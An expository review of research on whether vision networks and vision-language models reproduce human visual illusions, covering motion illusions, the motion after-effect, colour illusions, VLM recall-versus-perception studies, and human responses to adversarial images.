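PredNet predicts a frame, and researchers then measure the motion in it, whereas optical flow networks take in several frames and output the motion directly. Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten motion-estimation models on the rotating snakes illusion. Six were engineering designs, such as RAFT, which matches points between two frames. The other four drew on biology, including Dual, which imitates two kinds of human motion processing.

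Because eye movements matter so much to people, Rosario and colleagues simulated four viewing conditions:

- **Static:** every frame is the same.
- **Onset:** the figure replaces a blank screen.
- **Microsaccade:** the figure jumps by a small amount, as it does on the retina when the eye makes a tiny movement.
- **Saccade:** the figure jumps further.

The jumps ranged from 15 to 120 pixels across and the same distance up or down. Each network's output then had to match the rotation that people see. If *P*<sub>i</sub> is the motion arrow that the network gives at point *i* and *R*<sub>i</sub> is the arrow for a rotating disc, the score is

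*ρ* = Σ (*P*<sub>i</sub> · *R*<sub>i</sub>) / (|*P*| |*R*|)

where |*P*| and |*R*| are the overall lengths of the two sets of arrows. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means rotation the wrong way. If the network reports only that the whole figure has jumped sideways, the score is zero, because the arrows agree with the rotation on one side of the disc and oppose it on the other. This matters because most of the networks did little more than report the jump.

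Nine of the ten networks detected real rotation, so they could have represented the illusion, but only Dual came close to reproducing it. With small jumps, Dual's output for the grey and blue-yellow figures contained patches of anticlockwise motion, while the controls scored near zero. When Rosario and colleagues reversed the order of the segments, Dual's rotation also reversed. But the patches never joined into the smooth rotation that people see, and for red-green figures Dual often rotated the wrong way.

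The choice of eye movements affects these results more than the main comparison suggests. In a further test, Rosario and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each colour scheme with up to three jumps at random times, in random directions and of random sizes:

| Colours | People | Dual, chosen jumps | Dual, random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise, mainly with small jumps | Slightly clockwise, no different from the control |
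| Blue-yellow | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise |
| Red-green | Anticlockwise | Often clockwise | Anticlockwise |

Only the blue-yellow result holds in both. The reversed response to red-green figures and the success with grey ones both seem to depend on when and how the figure jumps. Random jumps imitate real eye movements more closely, though still only roughly, so the grey result is hard to count as a match with people.

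Rosario and colleagues then removed parts of Dual to find out what produced the rotation. Dual has a first-order channel, which detects moving differences in brightness, and a higher-order channel, which can also follow movement in colour and texture. It merges the two and refines the result in six rounds, letting distant parts of the picture influence each other. The first-order channel alone produced almost no rotation for the illusion, even after six rounds. The merged signal produced some rotation, which grew with each round.

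Removing either channel from Dual and retraining it greatly reduced its match with people. So did retraining it without both the videos of textureless objects and those of objects made of shiny or similar materials. All these versions still detected real rotation. Even after training on Dual's videos, RAFT and a relative of Dual that lacks the higher-order channel matched people much less well than Dual did. But retraining alone changed the illusion in PredNet, so researchers would need to train several copies of each version to be sure that the missing channel or videos caused the weaker match.

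Bach and Atala-Gérard's first-order model predicts the illusion, although Rosario and colleagues conclude that explanations based only on first-order motion may be incomplete. The failure of two other first-order models is therefore evidence against those models, but not against first-order explanations in general. Adding the limit on detector responses to one of the failed models would be a direct test.

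Different motion illusions also seem to need different explanations. In *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, presented in May 2026, Cheng, Rosario and colleagues tested two more figures. In the Ouchi illusion, a patch of checks seems to slide over a background of checks turned at right angles to it. Models with first-order motion detectors account for it well. Dual and its first-order relative both gave the patch and the background different speeds, while RAFT did not. None of the models captured the central drift illusion, in which wedges around a centre seem to rotate slowly even when people look straight at them.

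The Ouchi illusion is probably easier for a network to reproduce than the central drift illusion. It appears when the eyes move, and the simulated eye movement shifts the picture, so the network only has to misestimate that motion differently for two textures. In the central drift illusion, it has to turn a sideways jump into a rotation.

Networks can also fail to share illusions about objects that really move. In the double-drift illusion, a striped patch travels along one path while its stripes drift at right angles to that path, and people who see the patch out of the corner of the eye report a slanted path. Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, found that a network represented videos as similar when they had the same physical path, but not when they only looked alike to people. Blurring each frame away from a simulated point of gaze did not change this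 result.

### Could a network without memory have an after-effect?

If you watch stripes drift to the right for a while and then look at a still object, the object seems shifted to the left. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, tested for this motion after-effect in people, monkeys and networks. The illusion is useful for this test because the picture of the object is identical before and after the stripes.

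People watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, and for another 3 seconds before each trial. A picture of an object then appeared for a tenth of a second, and they clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. Different people took part in each condition, so some of the shift could reflect differences between the groups, but the vertical positions of the clicks did not change.

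The researchers recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques, an area best known for recognizing objects. They trained a decoder to estimate an object's position from the neurons' activity, then applied it unchanged after the monkeys had watched drifting stripes. The estimates shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion. The shift after leftward motion was 0.14 degrees to the right and not statistically significant, so the monkeys provide good evidence for only one direction.

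| Observer | Difference between the two directions of motion (degrees) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.33 |
| Macaque IT cortex | 0.84 |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | Less than 0.002 |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016 |
| SlowFast | 0.019 |

The image networks, which include CNNs and a ViT, could not have shown the after-effect in their normal form. They process one picture at a time and keep nothing from the last one, so the same picture always produces the same activity and decoded position, and training cannot change this. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) describes such systems as tied to pixel coordinates, but for a network without memory this follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to show it.

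Yakubovskaya and colleagues therefore added a kind of memory by making each unit's activity fade over time, at rates taken from the monkeys' neurons. This made the decoded positions less accurate but did not shift them. One likely reason is that a network that handles single frames has no units for direction of motion. Stripes drifting left and stripes drifting right consist of the same still pictures, so both tire the same units.

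ConvRNN and SlowFast do process earlier frames, so their results are more informative, but little in their training would have favored an after-effect. ConvRNN feeds activity back into itself, but it learned only to name objects in still photographs. SlowFast learned to name actions in video, which requires some use of motion but not a precise estimate of where a still object is. Two networks are also too few to represent all networks with memory. PredNet would be an obvious addition because it carries a record from frame to frame and learns to predict where things will be next.

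An earlier abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2024), reported a bias in SlowFast similar to the one in the monkeys but did not give its size. In the 2026 paper, SlowFast's shift is in the human direction but about 17 times smaller than in people, so the two results might differ more in size than in direction.

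In a separate experiment, the researchers worked out how adaptation had changed the monkeys' neural activity and applied the same change to the image networks. The positions decoded from the networks then shifted as perceived positions do in people. The networks' features can therefore represent the after-effect, but the change came from the monkeys' data, so the experiment does not explain how a network could produce it by itself.

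### Colours from a black-and-white disc

Benham's top is a white disc with black arcs. When it spins, people see faint colours on it, although it contains none. In *Predictive Networks Generate Motion-Induced Color Illusions*, Ueda, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2026) showed the spinning disc to networks trained to predict the next frame of natural videos, and faint colours appeared in the predicted frames. Nautilus reports that when the team moved the arcs or reversed the spin, the network's colours changed as they do for people.

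The training videos were natural scenes, computer graphics and simple films of moving red, green and blue squares. According to the National Institute for Basic Biology's *Why Do We See Colors in a Black-and-White Top?* (2026), the predicted colours also changed with the colours of the moving objects in these videos. This suggests that the networks learn which colours tend to go with which movements, and add those colours to a moving pattern that has none. Fast objects may have the most influence, since they are the hardest to predict and so cause the largest errors in training.

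Changing the training images changed the error, as it did with the networks trained on rotated photographs. This is better evidence about the error's source than PredNet's match with human perception on the rotating snakes, but it is evidence only about the networks. The institute suggests that the colours people see on the disc may also come partly from the brain's predictions, and not from the retina alone. If so, those colours should depend on what people have seen before. An experimenter could test this by showing people many hours of video in which fast objects are mostly one colour, then measuring whether the colours they see on the disc change.

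## When a vision-language model reports an illusion, does it see it or recall it?

Vision-language models (VLMs) from 2024 and 2025 mostly repeated the textbook answers about famous illusions, even for figures altered to make those answers wrong. A November 2026 study found that a newer model's answers follow the inducers (the parts of a figure that cause the illusion) in 16 of 25 illusions. Repeating textbook answers can't explain that, but a remembered rule about which line people see as longer could.

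The networks that name objects or remove noise have no language, so they could not have learnt an explanation of the Müller-Lyer figure. A VLM can learn from its training data that the lines are equal and that the line with tails looks longer. It can repeat either fact from memory, depending on the question, so its answer doesn't show that it measured the lines or that it has the illusion.

Here is what three invented models would answer if someone asked them which line of a Müller-Lyer figure looks longer:

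| Picture | Model that repeats an answer to the famous figure | Model that finds the tails and applies a remembered rule | Model that measures the line with tails as longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines, tails on the top one | Top | Top | Top |
| Equal lines, tails on the bottom one | Top | Bottom | Bottom |
| Equal lines, changed so that people see no illusion | Top, if the drawing still resembles the figure | Same | Same |
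| Tails on the top line, but the bottom line is much longer | Top | Top | Bottom |

Only the last model has the illusion in the sense that its processing of the image distorts the length. Researchers can't tell the three apart using the standard figure, so they have to alter it.

### Look-alikes and altered figures

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew look-alikes of ten famous images with the trick removed. The Müller-Lyer look-alike had shafts of obviously different lengths, and the look-alike of the ambiguous duck-rabbit was an ordinary duck. The leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. They even treated some plain control images as illusions, though Ullman included these only to check that the models could answer the questions.

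When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", the three models labelled nearly all the look-alikes as illusions. This second result is weaker evidence of recall, because a model may just accept a false premise in the question. The test was also small, and Ullman alone judged the answers.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* reports a larger test, with 132 pictures of six illusions, each at three sizes. Half were standard figures and half contained a real difference that reversed the right answer. All five models could name each illusion and give its textbook answer. These are the percentages they got right:

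| Model | Standard figures | Modified figures | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2 | 5.1 | 97.2 |
| o3 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 100.8 |
| o4-mini | 90.4 | 12.1 | 102.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 26.5 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7 | 65.9 | 108.6 |

The sums of the two scores are the most useful numbers here. A model that gives the textbook answer with probability *s*, whatever the picture contains, will be right on a share *s* of the standard figures and 1 − *s* of the modified ones, so its two scores will add up to 100%. A model that always detected the real difference would reach 200%.

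The sum is close to 100% for all five models. The paper singles out Claude Sonnet 3.7 because it did better on the modified figures, but that model's sum is only slightly higher than the others'. It gave the textbook answer less often, and changing the picture had little effect on how often it did so.

The same models made similar errors with pictures that contain no illusions. The researchers used an image generator to make realistic pictures of birds and mammals with an extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly only 2% of the time, and most of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number. Yet a decoder could read the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the activity of vision encoders, the image networks inside VLMs. This suggests that the encoders had picked up the extra leg and the error arose later.

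Unlike the previous two studies, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on the same illusion figures, using 52 participants, in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They used genuine illusions and fakes, such as an Ebbinghaus figure in which the disc that should look larger really is larger. They asked separately what the figure was actually like and how it appeared.

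On the genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images and Claude 3.5 for 61%, compared with 62.5% for people. Shinozaki and colleagues then looked at the fake versions of the illusions each model had answered correctly. GPT-4o gave the genuine illusion's answers for 81% of these fakes and Claude 3.5 for 94%, saying, for example, that one disc appears larger but the two are the same size. People's most common answer was right for every fake.

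Memory of the famous figures explains GPT-4o's errors better than Claude 3.5's. With the inducers removed, GPT-4o made this mistake on 38% of the images, while Claude 3.5 still made it on 88%. So Claude 3.5 often described two plain discs of different sizes as an illusion. The question may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to disregard how the figure appeared.

### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a test designed to separate the effect of memory from a general inability to compare lines or colours. It covers 27 illusions. Each original figure has perturbed versions, which contain a real difference at one of ten strengths. Both the original and perturbed figures have control images without the elements that induce the illusion. The 15 models answered each question in two forms, such as whether two lines are the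 same and whether they are different, and had to get both right to be scored as correct.

| Model | Original illusion | Perturbed illusion | Original control | Perturbed control | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |

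GPT-5 scored 92% on the original figures, but the correct answer there is the physical truth, so the score is not a sign that it shares human illusions. GPT-5 nearly always answered that the two items were equal, and it kept giving that answer when they weren't.

The last column compares the change in accuracy with and without the inducers:

*R* = | original illusion − perturbed illusion | / | original control − perturbed control |

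For GPT-5, this ratio is 87.3 / 44.3 = 1.97. Sun and colleagues take a value well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the image, and a value near 1 as a sign that the two compete. But a simpler explanation for *R* near 1 is that the inducers make the comparison harder, as any added clutter could. They lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.1 by 21 points on the original figures and 22 points on the perturbed ones.

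They also describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as relying on the current image more than on memory, because it did slightly better on perturbed figures than on originals, but its scores are evidence against this. Its two illusion scores add up to 96%, so its answers barely depended on whether there was a real difference. Its control scores add up to 145%, so it could detect many of these differences once the inducers were removed. The same holds for GPT-5, with sums of 96% and 149%. No model's illusion scores add up to more than 97%. When the inducers were present, the models mostly failed to detect the real difference, and they differed mainly in which answer they gave.

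These are averages over 27 illusions, and a model's accuracy can vary widely between them. Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly on 99% of the perturbed Müller-Lyer images but on none of the perturbed Ebbinghaus images.

An observer who really sees the illusion could also fail on perturbed figures. If the line that usually looks shorter is actually a little longer, the illusion may cancel the difference and make the lines look equal. Sun and colleagues therefore asked people to judge some of the images. Many models still missed differences that people detected about 95% of the time, so cancellation can't fully explain their errors.

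The results for different perturbation strengths are harder to interpret. Accuracy on the controls generally fell as the perturbation grew, from about 70% to 25% for GPT-5, even though a larger difference should be easier to detect.

Sun and colleagues next told the models to disregard prior knowledge and compare the two items carefully. On figures about size and length, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 14% on the originals and rose from 2% to 66% on the perturbed figures. They conclude that the instruction switched GPT-5 from memory to visual analysis. But the two scores added up to 100% before the instruction and 80% after it, so GPT-5 had mostly stopped answering "equal" rather than become better at detecting the difference.

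But on the control images, GPT-5 still called equal lines equal every time, so the new answers depended on the inducers. The instruction may have switched GPT-5 from one textbook answer, that the lines are equal, to the other, that they look different. Or GPT-5 may have begun to report an illusion it really has. GPT-5 was only asked whether the lines were the same, so we can't tell whether it would have picked the line that people see as longer.

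Sun and colleagues also showed the models only the inducers. With the shafts of the Müller-Lyer figure removed, all the OpenAI and Google models still answered that the two black lines were equal. This may not be recall, because the remaining fins are also lines and the models could be describing those. The Ebbinghaus version gives better evidence because the question asks about orange circles and the picture has none. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini still answered that the circles were the same size, but no Claude or Qwen model did.

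If the inducers trigger the wrong answer, weakening them should improve accuracy. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the images, reworded the questions and took a majority vote over five answers. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90% accuracy on original and modified figures.

Another approach is to test models on photographs instead of the famous drawings. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs of real scenes that mislead people. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 61% of the questions about them correctly. But the researchers found the photographs by searching the web for optical illusions, so some may have been in the model's training data along with an explanation.

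### The instruction ladder

Watanabe asked VLMs which line looks longer. The study covers 25 illusions, each in three versions: the normal figure, one with the inducers reversed, and a control that should cause no illusion. Watanabe drew each version four times, varying the colours, sizes and positions, which gave 300 images.

The "ladder" is a set of eight ways to ask about the same image:

1. State that the line opposite the illusion is longer, then ask which line looks longer.
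2. Ask which line looks longer.
3. Warn the model not to be fooled by appearances, then ask.
4. Ask which line is actually longer.
5. Say that the picture is an illusion, then ask which line looks longer.
6. Say what kind of illusion it is, then ask.
7. Give its name, then ask.
8. State that the lines are equal, then ask.

Watanabe asked each question in three wordings, 16 times per wording, which gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each ran with thinking (text that a model generates before its answer) on and off, so there were four settings and 460,800 answers in total.

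The models gave the illusion answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases when asked about the physical fact, and in 71% to 89% when they had been told the truth and were asked about appearance. Among the questions about appearance, only the one with the warning reduced the share of illusion answers; telling the models the truth or naming the illusion beforehand did not.

These shares don't show that the models were using the picture, because a model that prefers to answer "top" will often give the illusion answer by luck. For questions with two sides, Watanabe therefore calculated

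*D* = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

over the normal and reversed figures together. A fixed preference for "top" gives a *D* of 0.5, and answers that follow the inducers perfectly give 1. After the models had been told the truth, *D* averaged 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking but only 0.55 for Haiku without it. Haiku without thinking still gave plenty of illusion answers, but they had little to do with where the inducers were.

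Reversal doesn't help with a yes/no question, such as whether the lines look parallel, because the expected answer stays the same. For these figures, Watanabe subtracted the controls:

*Δ* = share of illusion answers on the illusion images − share on the control images

Here are some results for Sonnet with thinking, after it had been told the truth:

| Result | Questions with two sides (*D*) | Yes/no questions (*Δ*) |
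|---|---|---|
| Answers depended strongly on the inducers | Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Delboeuf, simultaneous contrast and checker shadow (all 1.00), rotating snakes (0.98) | Munker-White (1.00), Ehrenstein (0.92), Hering (0.89) |
| No sign of a human-like effect | Ponzo (0.46), vertical-horizontal (0.50), Jastrow (0.50) | Ouchi (0.00), Fraser spiral (0.00), Kanizsa (−0.21) |

Watanabe counted an effect as driven by the picture if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 0.5 for *D*, or entirely above zero for *Δ*. Sonnet met this criterion for 16 of the 25 illusions with thinking and 13 without. Haiku met it for 14 with thinking and 6 without.

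Recall is the likelier explanation for five of the figures, because the models also gave the illusion answer for their controls. One is the Fraser spiral, a set of separate circles that people see as a spiral. The models still called it a spiral when Watanabe removed the twisted pattern that causes the effect. They also reported motion in the controls for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings (rings that seem to turn as a viewer moves towards them), and a triangle in the Kanizsa control.

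The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, shows that a model can give a recalled answer and still use the picture. The models reported that the control rotated in 92% to 100% of cases. But when Sonnet with thinking had to name a direction for the illusion figures, 99% of its answers to the neutral question matched the direction that people see. The order of light and dark segments determines that direction, so Sonnet must have used the order in some way, though it could have combined it with a published description of the effect. Eye movements strengthen this illusion in people, and a VLM that receives one still picture has nothing like them, so a remembered description is more plausible here than for the Müller-Lyer figure.

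Reversal separates the first of the three invented models from the other two. A model can learn from text that one line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, but it has to get the position of the tails in a new drawing from the image. It could then either measure the line with tails as longer or recall that people see such lines as longer, and both would give *D* = 1. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

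The answers about physical fact don't settle this either. Watanabe checked that the models could detect real differences of 10%, but only on controls without inducers. In three of the four settings, they did so in at least 99% of cases. When VI-Probe combined real differences with inducers, models that had done fairly well on the controls failed. Sonnet may therefore have answered "same" because it measured the lines correctly, or because it recalled that the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are usually equal. Adding fins to the unequal lines would test this.

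A better experiment would measure the point of subjective equality. The experimenter would gradually lengthen the line that usually looks shorter until the model chose it as the longer one half the time, then repeat the test with different fin angles. The rule "the line with tails looks longer" doesn't specify how much longer, so a model that relied on it would not be expected to switch at the same length as people, or to switch earlier when the illusion is weaker. None of the VLM studies described here measured this.

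Watanabe also tested no people and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research. But in the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, only 29% of people saw a difference in the Ponzo figure. Sonnet showed no Ponzo effect, but without human data we can't tell whether people would have seen one in Watanabe's drawings. Both models also come from one developer, Anthropic.

### An illusion the models could not name

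Using an obscure illusion reduces the risk of recall. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture with a short line sloping upwards inside a circle at the lower left and eleven dots down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people usually choose one further down.

They asked 131 people and five VLMs which dot the line would hit, once counting from the top and once from the bottom. They combined the two answers, *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub>, into an index that runs from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the bottom one:

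index = ((*Q*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (11 − *Q*<sub>2</sub>)) / 2

People averaged 4.15, and only six of them chose the top dot when counting from the top. All five models erred in the same direction. Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a human-like bias that the models learnt from how people describe and label images, rather than from text about this particular illusion.

The figure has a serious weakness, though. The correct dot is the topmost, so every possible error is downwards. An observer who guesses at random will average 6 from either end, which gives an index of ((6 − 1) + (11 − 6)) / 2 = 5. Three of the five models are within 0.2 of that.

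We can also check whether a model has a particular dot in view. The fifth dot from the top is the seventh from the bottom, so the two answers should add up to 12. The third column below converts the answers counted from the bottom into positions from the top:

| Observer | Average answer, counting from the top | Average answer, counting from the bottom | The same answer as a position from the top | Index |
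|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 | 7.78 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "about four" from either end, which puts the line at two places nearly four dots apart. The two Qwen models answered "about five" both times. They seem to favour a number more than a place. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers varied far less than random ones would, but a habit of answering "five" would produce the same results without any illusion. Gemini was consistent and GPT-5.5 nearly so, but both placed the line much lower than people did.

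There is better evidence that people have a real bias, although the figure restricts their errors too. Watanabe and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Bouma and Andriessen, which found that lines close to horizontal look even closer to horizontal. This bias would push people's answers down the column.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether the models recognized the figure. Four VLMs never named it in 80 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time, so their failure to name this figure makes recall unlikely. The same failure is weaker evidence for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which named the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures in only 10% of attempts and never named the Kanizsa figure.

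Qwen2.5-VL-32B matters most here because its public weights let Watanabe and colleagues look inside it. They trained decoders on its vision encoder with 68 drawings of lines at 17 angles. The decoders estimated the angle to within about 2 degrees on average and the correct dot to within about 0.6 of a dot, while the model's answers were off by 4 to 6 dots. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the error arises in the language model.

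The encoder does seem to represent the angle, but the comparison favors it. The decoder learned the task from labeled examples, while the VLM had no such training. Each angle also appeared in four drawings, and the researchers tested the decoder on one drawing at a time after training it on all the others, so the training set always included three drawings with the same angle as the test drawing. Leaving out all four drawings of an angle would be a stricter test.

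To find where the error arises, the researchers started the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and converted the activity in each of the language model's 64 layers into probabilities for the digits 1 to 9. In layers 35 to 45, "1" was the most likely digit, with a probability of about 0.4 to 0.5. In the last layers, its probability dropped to 0.04, and "5" became the most likely digit at 0.29. Watanabe and colleagues interpret this as a correct answer that later layers overwrite.

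But "1" may have led in the middle layers for another reason, such as being a common digit in this kind of sentence. It rose in the same layers when the reply began "The topmost dot is the", which needs no judgement about the line. It didn't rise when the reply began "The number five is the", so it isn't the default in every sentence, but that sentence contains its own answer. The experiment used only one picture, for which the correct answer is 1, so it can't separate a correct judgement from a preference for that digit.

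Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers hardly changed when it was told to ignore prior knowledge or reason step by step, or when the question was given 390 different introductions, including one that cast the model as an octopus. Only telling it the correct answer brought the average close to 1. Illusions persist in people in a similar way, but a habit of answering "five" would also persist like this.

Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that future figures should put the correct dot in the middle of the column. If a rising line and a falling line both led to the sixth dot, and lines look closer to horizontal than they are, answers should fall below the sixth dot for the rising line and above it for the falling one. A model that favours the middle would answer "six" both times, so the experiment would also need lines that lead to other dots. If the correct answer were the eighth dot, and "8" was the leading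 answer in the middle layers before "5" replaced it, there would be much stronger evidence that the language model overwrites a correct judgement.

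## Do adversarial images made for networks also mislead people?

Adversarial images made for ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points, mostly in experiments where people can't answer just by recognizing the original object. Images made for adversarially trained networks can change what most people report seeing, but often because the attack has added something new to the picture.

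Researchers usually show networks illusions that were already known to mislead people. Here they do the reverse, showing people adversarial images, which a program computes to fool a network without regard to how people see them. The main human experiments date from 2018 to 2024, so their results concern the networks of those years.

### Brief glimpses

Computing a perturbation requires the network's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a human brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead computed perturbations to fool ten CNNs at once. A perturbation that fools several networks often fools another that wasn't used to compute it, and they wanted to know whether it would also fool people.

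In front of the networks they put a layer that blurs the image increasingly towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the perturbation from relying on details that people could not see. To push a photograph of a dog towards "cat", the program repeated this step:

*x*<sub>n+1</sub> = *x*<sub>n</sub> − 2 × sign(∂*J* / ∂*x*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, and *J* is −log P(cat). P(cat) is the geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities, which is low if even one network gives "cat" a low probability, so the perturbation has to work on all ten. Each step changes every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises P(cat), and no value may end up more than 32 from its original value. People can see a perturbation of this size, but anyone with time to look still recognizes the dog.

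The 38 participants saw each photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure caused some errors even on unaltered photographs, which made a small effect measurable. It also limited the brain's use of feedback, which the CNNs lack.

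A perturbation might cause errors just by damaging the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the animal. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time and the flipped ones at most 1.5%.

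In the second control, people chose between two wrong answers, such as dog and cat for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". Damage to the image of the aeroplane should favour neither answer, but people chose the target category more than half the time in all three groups of images. The bias was clear in quick responses but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

People also made more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

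Part of that increase may arise simply because a perturbation that lines up with the dog can cover its muzzle, while the flipped version covers something less important. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence of a directed effect, because hiding part of an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat.

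### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess its answer. Participants could take as long as they wanted. Many of the pictures were patterns that a program had evolved from scratch until a CNN labelled them with confidence. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob as a bagel.

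Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people matched the network more often than chance would predict. The figures were high, between 81% and 98%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) went back to the same data and calculated how often the average person matched the network:

| Pictures and task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
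|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static: match one of eight pictures to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine choices | 89% | 16% | 11% |
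| Photographs with a perturbed corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface texture: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the two tests with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the network once on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as beating chance, plus half of the people with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the group would score 26 + 37/2, or about 45%. None of the 335 people in these tests agreed with the network on half of the pictures.

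Still, 10% is nearly five times the chance level. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and simple shapes to rule out labels. For example, the network labelled one pattern, a bright orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess when the other three labels are random, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve an orange curve. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen its labels from a list of 1,000 with over 99% confidence.

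Dujmović and colleagues deliberately made this test hard by choosing competing labels for objects that resemble the pattern. The test shows that people can't single out the network's category, but they may still have something in common with the network, which may also be responding partly to the orange curve.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a general agreement between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like images to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, but people chose the networks' labels at chance, and no single image did better. They also tested 20 patterns on which ten networks mostly agreed. When given competing labels, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance, although these patterns should have worked well if fooling more networks made an image more persuasive to people. Elsayed and colleagues' strategy of attacking many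 networks may therefore depend on starting from a photograph, or on the simulated eye.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people really recognized most of these pictures. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to output a label either way. They also expected people to fail on perturbations spread thinly over a whole photograph, some too faint to change any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of human eyesight can't be the main reason for the disagreement between people and networks, because the same algorithm produced both patterns that people could match and ones they couldn't.

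### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much fainter perturbations by showing two versions of the same photograph side by side until the participant answered. For example, someone might see two pictures of an omelette and have to choose the more cat-like one. Because the omelette is equally visible in both, it gives no reason to prefer either picture, so even a slight influence of the perturbation could affect the choice.

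Three experiments, each with almost 400 people, used different pairs. The most any pixel value could change was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255.

| The two versions | Choices in the network's direction, above 50% |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored before being added | 5 to 7 points |
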